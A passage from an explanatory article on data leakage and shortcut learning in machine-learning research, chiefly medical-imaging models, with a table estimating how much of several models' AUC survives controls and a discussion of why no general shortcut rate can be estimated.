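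After correction, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. The logistic regressions were decades-old models that political scientists had designed to explain past wars rather than to maximise accuracy.

Even without leakage, a small test set can make one model look better than another when it isn't. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One of the nine reported an AUC of 0.85 from a test set with 11 outbreaks of war, for which Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95.

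By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The share of papers affected ranges from 18 of 122 in one neuroimaging review to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. Some of this variation comes from what the reviewers counted. The 48 of 71 studies listed for the review by Christodoulou and colleagues include some whose testing was unclear but not necessarily flawed. The list includes 16 of the 62 papers in the COVID-19 imaging review. About a quarter of those 62 papers therefore count as having leakage, while nearly nine-tenths had a high risk of bias and none were fit for clinical use.

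### How much performance survived in individual cases

Individual studies give a more direct measure, though only for a few models. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing, so the share of a model's skill that survives a control is roughly

(AUC after the control − 0.5) / (AUC before it − 0.5).

For the COVID-19 audio network, this is 0.119/0.346, or 34%. The table applies the formula to ten models tested in ways described earlier. The last column shows how much the deep model improved on nameable facts, where researchers measured it.

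| Model | Control | AUC before and after | Share surviving | Gain over nameable facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer slides | Hospitals kept separate | 0.798, 0.507 | 2% | – |
| Hip fracture, New York | Matched on patient traits and hospital process | 0.78, 0.52 | 7% | 0.02–0.04 |
| COVID-19 X-rays, COVIDx | Other sources | 1.00, 0.57–0.61 | 14–22% | – |
| COVID-19 audio | Matched on symptoms and background | 0.846, 0.619 | 34% | 0.03 |
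| Oestrogen receptor, breast cancer slides | Same tumour grade | 0.85, 0.66 | 46% | – |
| TP53 mutation, breast cancer slides | Same tumour grade | 0.84, 0.73 | 68% | – |
| Collapsed lung | Only cases without a chest drain | 0.87, 0.77 | 73% | – |
| Pneumonia, two hospitals pooled | New hospital | 0.931, 0.815 | 73% | 0.07 (over the hospital alone) |
| COVID-19 X-rays, Henry Ford | Other sources | 0.78, 0.75–0.79 | 89–104% | – |
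| Hip fracture, Adelaide | Matched on fewer variables | 0.99, 0.99 | About 100% | – |

The last column gives a range for the New York fracture model because the figure depends on the baseline. The full model of Badgeley and colleagues scored 0.04 higher than a baseline using both patient traits and hospital process variables, but only 0.02 higher than one using the process variables alone.

The last two columns can give quite different impressions. The New York model kept only 7% of its skill after matching and the audio network kept 34%, but both raised AUC by a few hundredths over what people could record. The audio network's small gain doesn't seem to hide a strong signal in one kind of patient. When Coppock and colleagues scored the network separately within groups of similar people, the results were consistent with an AUC of about 0.62 in every group.

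### Why the shares don't add up

These percentages are rough, and the lost part of the advantage is not necessarily the shortcut's contribution. AUC cannot exceed 1.0, so a model gains less from combining two cues that each work well alone.

Suppose a model uses a real sign of disease with an AUC of 0.70 and a shortcut with an AUC of 0.80. If both are normally distributed with equal variance in ill and healthy people, and independent within each group, the best combination has an AUC of about 0.84, or 0.34 above chance. Removing the shortcut leaves 0.20 of that 0.34, or 59%. Removing the real sign instead leaves 0.30, or 88%. One could therefore credit the real sign with 59% or 12% of the model's performance above chance, depending on which cue one removes.

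The controls also removed different things. Matching on symptoms or tumour grade removes real signs of disease, so the resulting losses are not by themselves evidence of a shortcut. Testing at another hospital removes whatever fails to transfer, which can also include real signs.

Sampling error makes some of the shares very uncertain. The matched fracture test had a confidence interval for AUC of 0.46 to 0.58, so the surviving share could be anything from zero to about 29%, even if the starting AUC of 0.78 were exact.

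### Why there is no general rate

The table's average is not a reliable estimate of the usual share of real signal, because the table includes only cases that somebody had a reason to investigate, and suspicious models attract more investigation. This can greatly inflate the apparent rate of shortcuts. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models owe most of their advantage to shortcuts, and auditors examine 30% of those but only 5% of the rest. They will examine 60 shortcut models and 40 others, so the apparent rate will be 60% when the true rate is 20%.

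Selection also affects the leakage counts, but it can make them too low. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* argues that medical fields dominate the Princeton list because they put more effort into reviewing published work, and that the total is probably a vast underestimate. *The Hunt for Data Leakage Reviews* (2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, supports the second point. It used language models to narrow 5 million papers to 1,000, and doubled the number of papers known to have leakage. Even a longer list doesn't give a leakage rate, because nobody knows how many of the unlisted papers are sound.

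Researchers seldom analyse successful models this way. The Adelaide fracture model is in the table only because the New York team reanalysed its test results. Similarly, a team other than Mirai's developers found that it depends on asymmetry. Many other models may have a genuine advantage that nobody has tried to divide between nameable features, shortcuts and unnamed signals.

External tests are more common, but they can make a model seem more or less reliant on shortcuts than it is. In the review by Suleman and colleagues, a model for finding multiple sclerosis lesions had an external AUC of 0.836. When researchers added computer-generated lesions to its training data, the external AUC rose to 0.933, close to the new version's internal AUC of 0.95. This suggests that a lack of variety in the training scans had lowered the external score, though the extra data might also have weakened a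 shortcut. A model can also keep its score at a new hospital because its shortcut works there too, as DeGrave and colleagues warned.

Even a complete set of audits would not produce one obvious rate, because most models probably use a mixture of cues and the rate depends on the cut-off for failure. Five of the ten models in the table fail if they must keep at least half of their skill, and eight fail if they must keep at least three-quarters. A count of papers can also give a very different picture from the best single study. Of the 93 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 from sound, 75 reported scores above 0.75, but the score in the largest study was 0.62 after accounting for symptoms.

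### What raises or lowers the odds

There is no general rate, but shortcuts are much more likely in some studies than in others, and how researchers gathered the data seems to matter most. If the ill and the healthy come from different collections, a shortcut is almost certainly available, and networks readily use one, as the COVID-19 models did. A shortcut is much less likely if every source supplies both groups in similar proportions. When Zech and colleagues made pneumonia equally common at their two hospitals, the gap between internal and external scores almost disappeared.

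A model has more shortcuts to exploit when its data come from a mixture of clinical settings. The New York fracture data came from emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients, while the Adelaide data came from emergency patients only. Even among emergency patients, fractures were about three times as common in Adelaide as in New York. Badgeley and colleagues suggest that Americans who can't afford care elsewhere may go to an emergency department with milder or long-standing complaints. The wider range of settings may be why the circumstances of an X-ray were more strongly linked to fractures in New York.

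Shortcuts are also more likely when the real sign is faint and examples are few, as with the New York model's 572 fractures. Badgeley and colleagues cite a study in which a network detected enlarged hearts poorly when trained on fewer than 50 positive examples, and stopped improving at about 200. A hairline fracture is much harder to see than an enlarged heart, so learning to detect one presumably takes more examples. A high-resolution crop of the relevant body part helps by making a faint sign easier to detect, as long as the crop doesn't remove a real sign elsewhere.

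The likelihood of a shortcut also depends on the label. A label based on a doctor's suspicion or choice of treatment can lead a model to learn how doctors behave. A patient's own report of pain, or a test given to everyone, carries less of that information. A shortcut is also less likely when the condition could plausibly change the image, as a broken hip can, unlike a dislike of refried beans.

A score far above what experts or earlier methods achieve should raise suspicion, especially in an internal test. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend working out the limits of prediction for a task and being more sceptical of results that exceed them. This advice is hard to apply when a model may have found a real signal that people haven't identified, because the model may well exceed the supposed limit by using it, as happened with predicting sex from retinal photographs.

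Good results on controls lower the odds that a lead comes from a shortcut, but how much depends on the control. A lead over age and sex alone is weak evidence against a shortcut, since the New York model's performance also held up after matching on those two. The evidence is much stronger if the lead remains after adjusting for symptoms, the clinician's reasons for ordering the scan and the machine used, or if it holds at hospitals with different equipment and routines. Kapoor and Narayanan also favour competitions in which a third party keeps the test data secret. These make leakage and selective reporting much harder, but a model that relies on a shortcut will still score well if the secret cases come from the same hospitals as the training data.
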